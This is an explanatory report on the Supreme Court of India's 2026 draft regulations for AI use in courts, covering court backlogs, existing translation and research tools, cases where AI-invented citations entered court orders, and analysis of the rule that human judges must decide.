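# India's Draft Rules on Artificial Intelligence in Courts

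## What the Supreme Court published, and why courts were already using AI

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) are draft rules on how judges, court staff, lawyers and litigants may use artificial intelligence (AI) in Indian courts. The Supreme Court AI Committee, which is made up of judges, prepared them, and the court published them on 3 June 2026. A second notice, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), extended the deadline for public comments to 15 July. The rules are not in force. The draft has 57 regulations. Under them, courts could use AI, with prior approval, for work such as legal research, translation, transcription and scheduling hearings, and every court would have to look for such uses. Human judges would still make all decisions on law, fact and sentence.

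### The courts and their backlog

India has a single hierarchy of courts. Most cases begin in the trial courts, called the district and subordinate courts. The 25 High Courts above them each serve a state or a group of states, hear appeals and supervise the trial courts in their territory. The Supreme Court in New Delhi hears appeals from the High Courts, and its rulings on the law bind every other court. Tribunals operate alongside this hierarchy. They are specialised bodies set up by statute to decide disputes in one field, such as the National Company Law Tribunal, which handles company disputes and insolvencies. Some statutory commissions also decide disputes.

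The draft covers both the judging and the office work of all these bodies. The regulations would apply to a clerk who uses software to prepare the day's list of hearings (the "cause list") and to a judge who uses it to look for precedents.

On 23 July 2026 the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the upper house of Parliament that 5.64 crore (56.4 million) cases were pending in the Supreme Court, the High Courts and the trial courts, according to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026). That count excludes tribunals. The breakdown by court level comes from two replies to the lower house, one from the Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) and a later one whose figures appear in Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (2026).

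| Level | Pending on 28 July 2025 | Pending in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 86,844 | 92,755 |
| High Courts | 6.33 million | 6.47 million |
| District and subordinate courts | 46.67 million | over 49.9 million |
| All three | 53.09 million | over 56.4 million |

The backlog thus grew by more than three million cases in about a year, almost all of them in the trial courts. This appears to contradict *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), a fact sheet from the government's Press Information Bureau, which says the courts are "consistently disposing of more cases than are filed each year". Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India* finds the opposite, that new cases outnumber disposals every year, and the official totals support this. *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the total had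 reached 5.8 crore by the middle of November. More than 7,300 posts in the district judiciary were vacant, along with nearly 300 High Court judgeships.

Software can address only part of the case backlog, which is the usual argument for AI in Indian courts. In his reply, Meghwal attributed delay to complex facts, the nature of the evidence, and how far lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants cooperate. The National Judicial Data Grid, the public dashboard that supplies the official figures, also records absent parties, missing documents and stays ordered by other courts. A transcription tool does not help when a witness fails to appear. Software can shorten clerical and preparatory work, such as typing up evidence, checking that papers are in order, translating judgments for people who cannot read English, and finding earlier rulings, and the courts' existing tools do this kind of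 work.

### Language models and hallucination

Most of these tools use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Speech recognition works this way, and so does the software that turns scanned pages into searchable text.

A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage, and small adjustments to its internal numbers make the correct continuation more likely next time. The trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions and draft documents, producing its text one word or fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Generative AI is the broader category, which also includes systems that produce images, audio, video or code.

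A fluent continuation can still be false, and such output is usually called a hallucination. Models are especially prone to hallucinating legal citations because citations are so regular in form. An Indian citation typically has the names of two parties, a year, the abbreviation of a law report and a page number. A model that has seen thousands of them can produce a new one that looks right in every detail but belongs to no judgment, so the reader has to look the case up to detect the error. A model can also cite a real judgment for something the court never held, and checking that the case exists will not catch this subtler error. The committee's definition of hallucination in the draft covers both errors, since it includes the "misstatement, or erroneous representation" of precedents, statutes and evidence as well as their fabrication.

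Non-existent case law had already influenced court judgments in India by the time the draft appeared, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026) presents the rules as a response to fake judgments in legal proceedings.

### The tools that came before the rules

AI reached the courts through the e-Courts Mission Mode Project, a computerisation programme the government launched in 2007. Mehta and Nayak (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, date the judiciary's serious experiments with digital technology from this project. Its first phase put computers and basic networks into more than 14,000 courts. The second, from 2015 to 2023, brought electronic filing, the data grid and far more video conferencing. The third runs from 2023 to 2027 and includes scanning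 old paper records, of which the courts have now digitised over 7.5 billion pages. Without this earlier work, research and translation tools would have had little text to process.

The third phase has a budget of ₹7,210 crore. According to the cost table published by PMIndia, the prime minister's website, ₹53.57 crore (about 536 million rupees) of this goes to "Future Technological Advancements". That is about 0.7 per cent of the total, and less than half of the ₹112.26 crore for live audio-visual streaming from 300 court complexes. *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), an earlier paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists blockchain as well as AI under this budget line.

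That paper, from February 2026, is the fullest official account of the tools. The tool with the most output is SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), which translates the Supreme Court's English judgments and orders into 18 Indian languages. Judges write most judgments in English, a language most litigants do not work in. The translations go on a free public portal, and committees at the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee their quality. By March 2025 the portal held more than 83,000 translated judgments, 36,344 of them in Hindi.

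Transcription began with the Supreme Court's Constitution Benches, panels of at least five judges that hear major constitutional questions. Speech-recognition software transcribes the oral arguments in near real time, a person checks the text, and the court publishes it. The court has been extending the system to ordinary hearing days. Kerala's High Court adopted its own AI policy in 2025 and has made a tool called Adalat AI compulsory across the state for recording witness testimony, according to a Hindi news report by Jagran (2026) on how AI is changing India's courts. Errors matter more in testimony than in lawyers' arguments, because a witness's recorded words are evidence and a wrong word can affect the verdict.

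Two tools help with research. SUPACE (Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency) is meant to find relevant precedents and help judges understand the facts of a case. It is the better known of the two but less used. The Press Information Bureau's February paper lists it first among the tools "supporting courts", but later says it is still experimental and not yet in regular judicial use. Jagran still described it as experimental in November. The other tool, LegRAA (Legal Research Analysis Assistant), analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research material for judges. Officials say it is only a research aid and does not recommend outcomes or draft judgments on its own.

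Judges can also dictate orders and judgments through ASR-SHRUTI, a voice-to-text tool, and translate them with PANINI. Both are part of Digital Courts 2.1, an application for handling cases without paper. In the Supreme Court's registry, the office that receives filings, a prototype tool built with the engineering institute IIT Madras checks new petitions for defects such as faulty formatting or breaches of the filing rules. It flags possible defects for an official to check, but does not accept or reject petitions. About 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, have access to the prototype.

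Coverage of the courts' technology also mentions SuSahay. *Technology Has Democratised Legal Profession* (Shrivastava, 2026), a report on an August 2026 speech by the Chief Justice, lists it next to SUVAS among its topics.

It is less clear than the list suggests how much of this use is routine. In February the government described the deployments as either fully operational or in controlled pilots. Its August fact sheet lists transcription, translation, LegRAA, dictation and defect-checking as all under pilot testing, although the translation pilot had by then produced tens of thousands of published translations. The two documents also differ on what AI is for. The February text stresses that AI stays away from the core of judicial decision-making, while the August fact sheet includes "judicial decision-making support" among the things AI is to improve. A national rule would have to define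 what that phrase may cover.

### From committee to draft

Until 2026 there was no such rule. In early December 2025 Meghwal told the lower house that the Supreme Court had issued no formal policy or guidelines on AI, since the tools were still in a controlled pilot phase. He said the judiciary was concerned about algorithmic bias, weaknesses in language and translation, privacy and security, and the need to check output by hand. The court's eCommittee, which sets its technology policy, had reported no systemic bias in the pilots so far.

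Days later, Chief Justice Surya Kant reconstituted the Supreme Court AI Committee, a change the court announced on 10 December. Lokmat Times' *CJI Kant reconstitutes SC's Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2025) lists the members. Justice P.S. Narasimha of the Supreme Court chairs the committee. The other judges are Justice Sanjeev Sachdeva, Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, and three other High Court judges, Raja Vijayaraghavan V. (Kerala), Anoop Chitkara (Punjab and Haryana) and Suraj Govindaraj (Karnataka). The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Supreme Court reconstitutes AI Committee* (2025), called it a four-member committee, although this list has five judges. Anupam Patra, the Supreme Court's registrar for technology, is member-secretary, and Ashish J. Shiradhonkar of the eCommittee is a special invitee.

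The Chief Justice asked the committee to guide and oversee the adoption, development and deployment of AI tools, with the aims of efficiency, accessibility and transparency. The same committee therefore wrote the limits on AI in courts and is responsible for introducing it, which may help explain why the draft includes both prohibitions and a presumption in favour of adoption.

The notice of 3 June 2026 calls the text a "preliminary draft", and parts of it are unfinished. The list of definitions ends on the word "and", and the two annexures that the disclosure rules depend on are missing. The draft forbids outcomes reached through an algorithm "alone" or based "solely" on AI-generated material, which would still allow AI to assist a judge who then decides. Early press coverage made it sound stricter. Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites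 Feedback*, wrote that the regulations seek to prohibit the use of AI to reach decisions, and The Pioneer reported that using AI to reach judicial outcomes was strictly forbidden.

The public initially had a little over two weeks, until 20 June, to comment. On 16 June the committee extended the deadline to 15 July, for a total of six weeks, citing the comments already coming in and requests for more time. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, one of the bodies that responded, urged caution in deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's 18 July report, *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

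Since then the Chief Justice has continued to make the draft's general case in public. On 1 October he said that courts should use technology to widen access to justice but that AI could not replace judges' decision-making, according to Webindia123's *AI can assist courts, but cannot replace judges* (2026). Two days later, Business Standard's *Balance AI-driven judicial transformation with constitutional values* (2026) reported his call to embrace AI while protecting dignity, equality, liberty and fairness. Jagran's report of 24 November still called the rules a draft. No revised version or notification bringing them into force had come to light by early December 2026.

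Even after the text is final, the regulations could take effect at different times in different courts. The Chief Justice of India would set the starting date for the Supreme Court by notification in the Official Gazette. Each High Court's chief justice would do the same for that court and for the courts, tribunals and commissions within its jurisdiction, and could bring in different provisions on different dates. India has 25 High Courts, so the regulations could be in force in Kerala but not in neighbouring Karnataka. The draft also names no statute as authorising the regulations.

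### The ten chapters

Chapter I (regulations 1 to 3) covers commencement, scope and definitions. Chapter II (4 to 17) has fourteen general principles, beginning with human primacy and ending with a preference for innovation over restraint. Chapter III (18 to 21) sets out the permitted and prohibited uses. Chapter IV (22 to 34) would create a permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court to set minimum standards, with its own committees and research centre, and an AI Committee and AI Secretariat for the Supreme Court and each High Court. Chapter V (35 to 45) covers supervision, from assessing a tool before approval to yearly audits and a database of incidents. It also contains the duty to disclose the use of AI to the court or the parties. Chapter VI, a single long regulation (46), covers private suppliers. Chapter VII (47 and 48) covers data protection and security, and Chapter VIII (49 to 51)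 covers the training of judges, advocates and staff. Under Chapter IX (52 and 53), a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI could apply to the court that used the system. Chapter X (54 to 57) sets out how the regulations relate to other laws, who may relax them, and how the committee is to review them.

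## How invented judgments reached Indian court orders

While the Supreme Court AI Committee was preparing its draft, the Supreme Court was hearing two cases about orders that relied on nonexistent judgments. In one, a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh had copied four invented rulings from an AI tool. In the other, a company law tribunal in Mumbai had supported an insolvency order with six authorities, all of them wholly or partly false. Justice P.S. Narasimha, who chairs the committee, heard both cases with Justice Alok Aradhe. In March 2026, two other Supreme Court judges dealt with a litigant whom the Bombay High Court had penalised for citing an invented case.

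The false references in both orders were to Supreme Court rulings. In "(2013) 14 SCC 95", for example, SCC stands for Supreme Court Cases, a standard law report. Since the Supreme Court's rulings bind every other court, an invented one can appear to settle a question that is still open.

### The trial judge in Vijayawada

The Andhra Pradesh case began in 2019, when the plaintiffs sued for an injunction in a land dispute. The trial court later appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports to the judge. The commissioner had to find out, with a government surveyor's help, whether the disputed plot lay inside land that one of the defendants had bought in 1989. The defendants, Gummadi Usha Rani and another, asked the court to strike out the commissioner's report, alleging that he or she had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used the surveyor.

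On 19 August 2025 the trial judge refused, reasoning that the report was one piece of evidence among others and that the defendants could challenge it at trial. She cited four rulings, one of which, *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, was dated 1071, nearly nine centuries before the Supreme Court existed.

The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four judgments by reference or by party name, and raised this with the High Court. On 26 September the High Court asked the trial judge to explain. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari set out her answer in the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*. She had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the references it displayed and put them into her order. She searched the law journals and official databases only after the High Court's query, and found none of the judgments.

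The false citations therefore came from the judge's own research. Bar and Bench's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment* correctly attributed them to the trial judge, but Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, wrote that a litigant had cited them.

Justice Tilhari let her order stand. In his judgment of 21 January 2026, he held that a non-existent citation is no reason to set an order aside if the judge stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts. If the AI tool had led the judge to misstate or misapply the law, the order would be set aside. He then compared the order with real Supreme Court decisions, which had held that a commissioner's report may assist a court but does not bind it, and that the parties may contest it. The trial judge had said much the same, so the invented citations had not disadvantaged the defendants.

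He also warned that "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence should be preferred". The earlier AI cases he discussed, two from England and one from Bombay, all concerned false authorities that a litigant or lawyer had put before a court. The opponent can object to such a citation, and the judge can disregard it. But when a judge adds an authority during private research, the parties first see it in the finished order and can challenge it only by appealing.

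The defendants went to the Supreme Court, where Justices Narasimha and Aradhe took a much more serious view. In their order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they declared that a decision based on invented judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They sent notices to the Attorney General and the Solicitor General, the government's two senior law officers, and to the Bar Council of India, the statutory body that regulates the legal profession. They also appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist them.

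The judges told the trial court not to act on the commissioner's report in the meantime. The Tribune's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel* (2026) reported that they told it not to proceed with the case at all, which goes further than the order's wording.

The order listed the case for 10 March, but the next hearing in press reports was on 5 May. According to Shrivastava, the judges then asked the Bar Council to form an expert committee to report to the court, but made clear that they were not passing a formal order. They also asked who is responsible when research on the judge's side produces a false citation. The Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, said he would consult the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology before giving his views. Divan suggested that the court use a white paper on AI in the judiciary, from its own Centre for Research and Planning, as a starting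 point for directions.

At the same hearing, the judges partly blamed hallucination on India's lack of "sovereign" language models, meaning models under national control, and on the possible use of open-source algorithms. This diagnosis is doubtful, because a model trained in India would generate text in the same way and could also invent citations. Checking citations against a database of real judgments would help more, and Bar and Bench reported that the court also saw a need for a sovereign database.

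The judges adjourned the case to 26 May. No final ruling had come to light by early December 2026, so it appears to be still undecided what should happen to a judge who relies on invented law.

### Six authorities in an insolvency order

The Mumbai case involved far more money, and the false citations survived an appeal. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had granted a facility of ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees) to Pan India Utilities Distribution, and Essel Infraprojects guaranteed the loan. After the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel over a claimed debt of ₹87.43 crore, according to Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment*.

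Essel argued that it no longer owed anything because its liabilities had passed to other group companies through a demerger and a later amalgamation. On 28 August 2024 a two-member bench of the tribunal rejected this argument and admitted the bank's application. It declared a moratorium on claims against Essel and appointed an interim resolution professional to take over the insolvent company's management from its directors. One of the directors, Pooja Ramesh Singh, appealed.

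The tribunal had cited six Supreme Court judgments in its order. The Supreme Court later checked each of them and published the results in its judgment of 2 July 2026, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*.

| Authority in the tribunal's order | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The reference belongs to a real judgment between other parties, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*. The quoted paragraph does not exist. |
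| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | The citation is correct. The quoted paragraph does not exist. |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | The citation does not exist. |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | The citation does not exist. |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | The citation is correct. The quoted paragraph does not exist. |
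| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | The citation does not exist. |

Three of the six cited judgments did not exist. The other three were real, but the paragraphs attributed to them were invented, which looking up the citation alone would not reveal. According to The Pioneer's *SC concerned over lawyers using AI tools to file petitions*, Justice B.V. Nagarathna of the Supreme Court had complained of the same practice in lawyers' filings, saying it made the contents very difficult to verify and added to the judges' work.

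Singh appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025. The appellate tribunal listed all six authorities when it summarised the order under appeal, and did not notice that anything was wrong with them. Bar and Bench reported that it had only recorded the citations without relying on them. It based its decision on a clause in the guarantee deed under which a merger would not end the guarantee. Singh's side does not appear to have raised the problem at this stage either. The arguments that the Supreme Court recorded from the appeal concerned the demerger and a 2017 loan letter that did not mention the guarantee.

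The false citations came to light in May 2026, about twenty months after the tribunal's order, when Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, told the Supreme Court that all but two of them were unverifiable. The judges asked for an affidavit setting out the discrepancies. The two exceptions may have been the two judgments with correct references, but the paragraphs quoted from those two were also invented.

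The bank then swore in its own affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the six authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court recorded this account without making a finding on it, and its judgment contains no explanation from the tribunal's members like the one the trial judge in Vijayawada gave. The Court also observed that courts implicitly trust lawyers when they cite precedents, and that checking every one would be a hardship. If the bank's affidavit is right, this observation has little to do with the case, because no lawyer had supplied the citations.

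### When one false citation is enough

The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' orders. It held that a decision resting on invented material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected the outcome directly or indirectly. Such a decision must be set aside "even if an iota" of invented material enters the decision-making. The judges compared false precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, because the harm is invisible until it is too late. They said the ruling does not affect the rightful use of AI.

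The July judgment sets a much stricter test than Justice Tilhari's, which was whether the law in the order was right. That no longer matters, so the order in Vijayawada would presumably be set aside too, although he found nothing wrong with its reasoning. A sensible argument for strictness is that nobody can reliably work out afterwards how far an invented authority influenced a judge, and the judge who relied on it is poorly placed to say. Upholding every order with a defensible result would also give judges less reason to check their sources.

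The strict rule burdens the parties, however. The bank's application dates from 2023, and in July 2026 it went back to the tribunal for a fresh decision. The Supreme Court expressed no opinion on the merits, asked the tribunal to decide preferably within two weeks, and kept matters as they stood until then. The guarantee deed still contains the clause, so the tribunal could reach the same result with real authorities. The bank would then have lost almost two years over citations it says it never made. The rule also gives a losing party a reason to search an otherwise sound order for one bad reference.

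It is also unclear how far the rule extends. A judge who names an invented case to reject it has not relied on it, so that judgment presumably stands. The appellate tribunal had done little more than repeat the six names, and its judgment was still set aside, but it had upheld an order that the Supreme Court was setting aside anyway. A clerk can also mistype a page number without using AI, and a reader who looks up the reference may not be able to tell whether the case was invented or the citation was mistyped.

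The July judgment was milder towards judges than the February order. In February the same two judges had called a trial court's decision "misconduct". In July they used that word only for an advocate who cites invented judgments without verifying them, and called a judge's reliance on such judgments "a serious lapse". They directed the Bar Council to act on lawyers' conduct but gave no similar direction about judges or tribunal members, even though judicial research was the admitted source of the false citations in Vijayawada and the likely source in Mumbai.

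The judges wrote that court orders could not resolve the wider problem, which needed public policy and enforceable rules. They said regulations were under discussion and would follow in due course. When they delivered the judgment, Justice Narasimha's committee was still taking public comments on the draft, including its measures to prevent invented precedents like those he was ruling on. The July holding already binds the lower courts, but the draft's duty to verify AI output and its remedies for misuse will have no force until the chief justices bring them into effect.

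### A litigant's written submissions

In the Heart and Soul Entertainment case, the suspected false citation came from a party, and the judge caught it before it could influence the result. The company was fighting eviction from a flat. Its director, Mohammed Yasin, argued the case himself in the Bombay High Court and filed written submissions that relied on a judgment called *Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates*, without supplying a reference or a copy. Justice M.M. Sathaye and his law clerks searched for the judgment but could not find it, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court imposes ₹50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-generated submissions*.

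The judge inferred from the document's green tick-boxes, bullet points and repetition that Yasin had used ChatGPT or a similar tool. These features are weak evidence by themselves, since people also write repetitive submissions with bullet points, and the failed search mattered more. On 7 January 2026 he ordered Yasin to pay ₹50,000 to a medical fund for the High Court's employees and restored the eviction order, as SCC Online's *Bombay HC imposes Rs 50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-Generated Submissions* (2026) reported. He warned that advocates who did the same could be referred to the Bar Council, according to LiveLaw's *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions*.

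Yasin took the case to the Supreme Court but contested only the High Court's remarks about the non-existent judgment, which he said he had never cited. In *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. v. Deepak s/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026), an order of 20 March, the Supreme Court deleted the remarks "as a matter of indulgence" without deciding whether he had cited the judgment. The judges said that the "menace is rampant in all Courts now", in India and throughout the world, and that the Supreme Court was already considering the problem.

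Secondary accounts disagree about who these judges were. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* names Justices Narasimha and Aradhe and dates the statement to 26 March. The order names Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi, so Supreme Court judges other than those who heard the Vijayawada and Mumbai cases share the concern.

### What the Bar Council has to do

The July judgment turned the oral request of 5 May into a formal direction. The Bar Council of India must set up a committee on lawyers who submit invented material as precedent. It must also lay down a guiding principle to prevent this and specify the disciplinary action for a breach. The judges asked for "utmost seriousness" but set no deadline.

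The Council had already stated its general position by then, in an answer to a parliamentary question. Advocates may use AI for preliminary research, drafting help, summaries, transcription and similar work, it said, but must check every statute, precedent and quotation against an authoritative source. Choudhury reported the answer in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* on 4 June, the day after the draft came out. An advocate who files a false case cannot blame the software, the Council said, because "the machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court". In its view, AI tools have no legal personality and cannot be disciplined, so the advocate is always responsible.

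That answer makes clear where the duty lies, but it is not the scheme of prevention and discipline that the Supreme Court later ordered. No announcement of a committee or new norms had come to light by early December 2026, although the Council may have taken steps it has not publicised. Warnings have continued, and in November Justice Prasanna B. Varale of the Supreme Court cautioned lawyers against relying blindly on AI when they draft court filings, as Joshi reported in *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings*.

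Rules from the Council could cover India's lawyers, who number roughly 1.8 million according to the German broadcaster DW. They would not cover the trial judge in Vijayawada, the tribunal members in Mumbai or a litigant like Yasin who argues his own case. The courts need their own rules for those users, and the draft is meant to provide them.

### How common the problem is

There is no reliable count of such cases in India. Even a full list of the known ones would not show how often false citations occur, because a false citation becomes known only if someone checks it and the result becomes public.

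Justices Bindal and Bishnoi gave no figures when they called the problem rampant, but other judges have described particular incidents. The Tribune reported that the Supreme Court expressed alarm at AI-drafted petitions on 17 February 2026, after a non-existent judgment called "Mercy versus Mankind" appeared in one. The Pioneer reported that Chief Justice Surya Kant said lawyers had cited a series of such judgments in Justice Dipankar Datta's court.

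Some other claims are still only allegations. A company in another large insolvency dispute has told the Supreme Court that its case also involves fictitious citations, according to The Law Reporters' *India SC to Probe claim of AI-created Citations in Major Insolvency Dispute*. In May, Bar and Bench reported that the Delhi High Court would examine a claim by the airline Akasa Air that a district court had used AI in a judgment. A careful count would separate the use of AI from the citing of invented law. It would also exclude fabricated evidence, which the Supreme Court complained about in January in connection with divorce cases.

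The known cases show that invented judgments can get into the orders of both a trial court and a specialised tribunal, and that an appeal may not remove them. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because each was noticed only after someone looked up a reference. The defendants in Vijayawada raised the problem within about five weeks of the order. In Mumbai, where senior lawyers were involved and a debt of ₹87.43 crore was at stake, it came to light only in the second appeal. A false citation in a small case that nobody appeals could stay in the record indefinitely.

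## The rule that judges, not AI, decide cases

Under the Supreme Court of India's draft, a judge could use an AI tool but would have to make the decision and answer for it. The trial judge in Vijayawada had to answer for her order when she explained to the High Court why it cited judgments that did not exist. Regulations 4, 8(1), 20(1)(b), 20(1)(c), 20(1)(i) and 40 contain this rule. They would forbid judgments that no human judge has considered, but AI could still have considerable influence on what the judge decides.

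### The wording

Regulation 4 requires AI to stay "strictly subservient to human judgment" and allows it only to assist. AI may not "supplant or compromise" a judge's independent authority, and only judicial officers may make final decisions on questions of law, fact and justice.

Regulation 8(1) makes an officer who decides something with the help of AI exclusively accountable for the decision. If the decision is "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful", the officer cannot escape accountability by blaming the tool's output, a hallucination, or the system being a black box, meaning that its reasoning cannot be explained. Because of the word "palpably", a judge might argue that the bar on excuses does not cover an error that nobody could readily spot. AI errors are often hard to see, and the appellate tribunal in the Mumbai case repeated six false citations without noticing. The better reading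 is probably that the judge is still accountable for such errors, because the opening words of the regulation cover all decisions made with the help of AI.

The central prohibition, regulation 20(1)(b), bars algorithmic decision-making "alone" from producing a judgment, order or finding, and bars courts from basing one "solely" on AI-generated material. The draft defines algorithmic decision-making broadly, as any use of an algorithm's output, even in part, to inform, recommend or arrive at a decision. This includes a judge reading an AI summary before ruling. But the ban applies only when nothing else supports the outcome, so a judge who also read the pleadings or briefly heard the lawyers could say that the decision had another basis.

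Under regulation 20(1)(c), no AI system may "perform the function of adjudication or sentencing" without a human in the loop. Read literally, this lets a system perform that function if a human is in the loop, which contradicts regulation 4. The rest of the clause is stricter, making AI output on these questions "advisory only" and requiring "independent judicial evaluation" of it. This evaluation is the most demanding requirement the regulations place on judges, because a judge who signs without thinking has not evaluated anything. However, the draft does not define the phrase. Its definition of human in the loop requires human review, supervision and verification, without specifying how thorough the review must be or whether the reviewer must look at the underlying papers.

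Regulation 20(1)(i) forbids any use of AI that "may compromise" the confidentiality of judicial deliberations or the independence of the decision-making process. The confidentiality part is fairly easy to apply, for example to a judge who pastes a half-written judgment into a public chatbot and so sends it to an outside company. The independence part is harder to apply, because if every influence on a judge's thinking counted as a compromise, the clause would forbid the advisory use that regulation 20(1)(c) allows. The independence part presumably has a narrower target, such as a supplier or an official who could steer a tool's answers.

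Regulation 40 gives the officer nominated to supervise an AI system "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" its output, using independent professional judgment. The officer therefore doesn't have to follow the tool, but may also accept its output unchanged without giving reasons. The officer may be a registry official rather than the judge, in which case the judge's freedom to reject the output comes from regulation 4.

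Elsewhere the draft provides for AI to play a part in judging. Regulation 26(2) directs a committee of the proposed Apex Body to develop and deploy tools "to assist in adjudication". Regulation 16(1) sets two further limits: AI may not replace humans in decision-making, and courts may not use it to predict the outcome of disputes. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi, Mishra, Narain and colleagues object that regulation 20 omits the ban on predicting outcomes. A Chief Justice can relax most of the regulations but not the prohibitions in regulation 20, so they conclude that the ban has no express protection. It does have some, because a relaxation may not violate the general principles in Chapter II, which include regulation 16. Regulations 4 and 8(1) have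 the same protection, but regulation 40, which is in a later chapter, does not.

Early press coverage tended to overlook the words "alone" and "solely", although The Pioneer quoted "alone" in its opening paragraph. An opinion column in the same newspaper, *Supreme Court AI rules* (Sahdev, 2026), appeared under a line saying that the court "bans AI for judges". The column listed bail eligibility and sentencing among the banned uses. It is right about bail, because the draft bans risk scoring outright, but wrong about sentencing, where a judge may take advice from a tool.

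### One case, four requests

Suppose a district judge has to decide a theft case with a 500-page file. The judge asks an AI tool, which the High Court's AI Committee has approved, for a summary of the file, the strongest argument on each side, a draft order and a proposed sentence. The judge adopts all four unchanged.

The draft lists document summarisation as a permitted use, so a judge may ask AI for a summary. But regulation 20(1)(b) prohibits basing findings of fact, as well as final judgments, solely on AI-generated information. A judge who takes the facts from the summary without opening the file would break this rule. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. A reader can check a citation against a database, but even a careful reader of the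 summary can't tell what is missing without redoing the work. If the summary omits that the main witness withdrew an identification under cross-examination, the judge could convict without knowing about the withdrawal.

**The arguments.** Asking for both sides' arguments probably counts as legal research, which is also on the list. If it does not, regulation 19(2) requires separate written approval. The tool does not choose between the sides, so this fits the idea of assistance well. But it may argue one side better than the other, or raise a point that neither lawyer made. If the judge relies on such a point without telling the parties, they first learn of it from the judgment, as the parties in Vijayawada did with the invented citations. Regulation 5 requires courts using AI to respect natural justice, which includes a party's right to answer the case against them.

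The permitted list includes standard forms, notices and summonses, but not orders that decide a case, so a judge would need specific approval under regulation 19(2) to draft one with AI. It also matters a great deal when the judge reaches a decision. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a federal trial judge in Texas, named Rodriguez, who sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling after deciding the case. That practice would satisfy the draft rules if the judge also checks the text. A judge who asks for an order before deciding lets the tool's output determine who wins. Schlegel, a judge, warns other judges in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a tool used before the judge has read the record and heard argument can start to shape the analysis. The draft rules do not distinguish between these two practices, which could produce identical signed orders.

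Regulation 20(1)(c) treats AI output on sentencing as advice, which implies that judges may receive it. The tool could not base a suggested sentence on how likely the defendant is to reoffend, because that would be risk scoring. The judge may adopt the tool's figure after an independent evaluation, and sometimes that figure will be right. But a judge who has just read "eighteen months" cannot easily tell what sentence would have seemed right otherwise.

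Each of these steps might be allowed on its own, but together they mean that the facts, arguments, reasoning and sentence all came from the tool. The defendant could argue that the outcome rested solely on AI-generated material and that nobody evaluated it independently. The judge could reply that nothing took effect until a human signed it, so a human was the "determinative authority" that regulation 20(1)(b) demands. The defendant has the better argument, because "independent judicial evaluation" must mean more than a signature. But the lack of evaluation would be hard to prove, because the published text requires courts to declare their use of AI but doesn't require a record of how closely the judge examined the output.

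### Automation bias

The main objection to the draft is that people tend to approve machine output without real scrutiny, even when their job is to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this tendency, automation bias, as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In fields such as aviation, users have overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. The report also finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable. If accountability reduces the bias, regulation 8(1) may help by giving judges a reason to look for errors.

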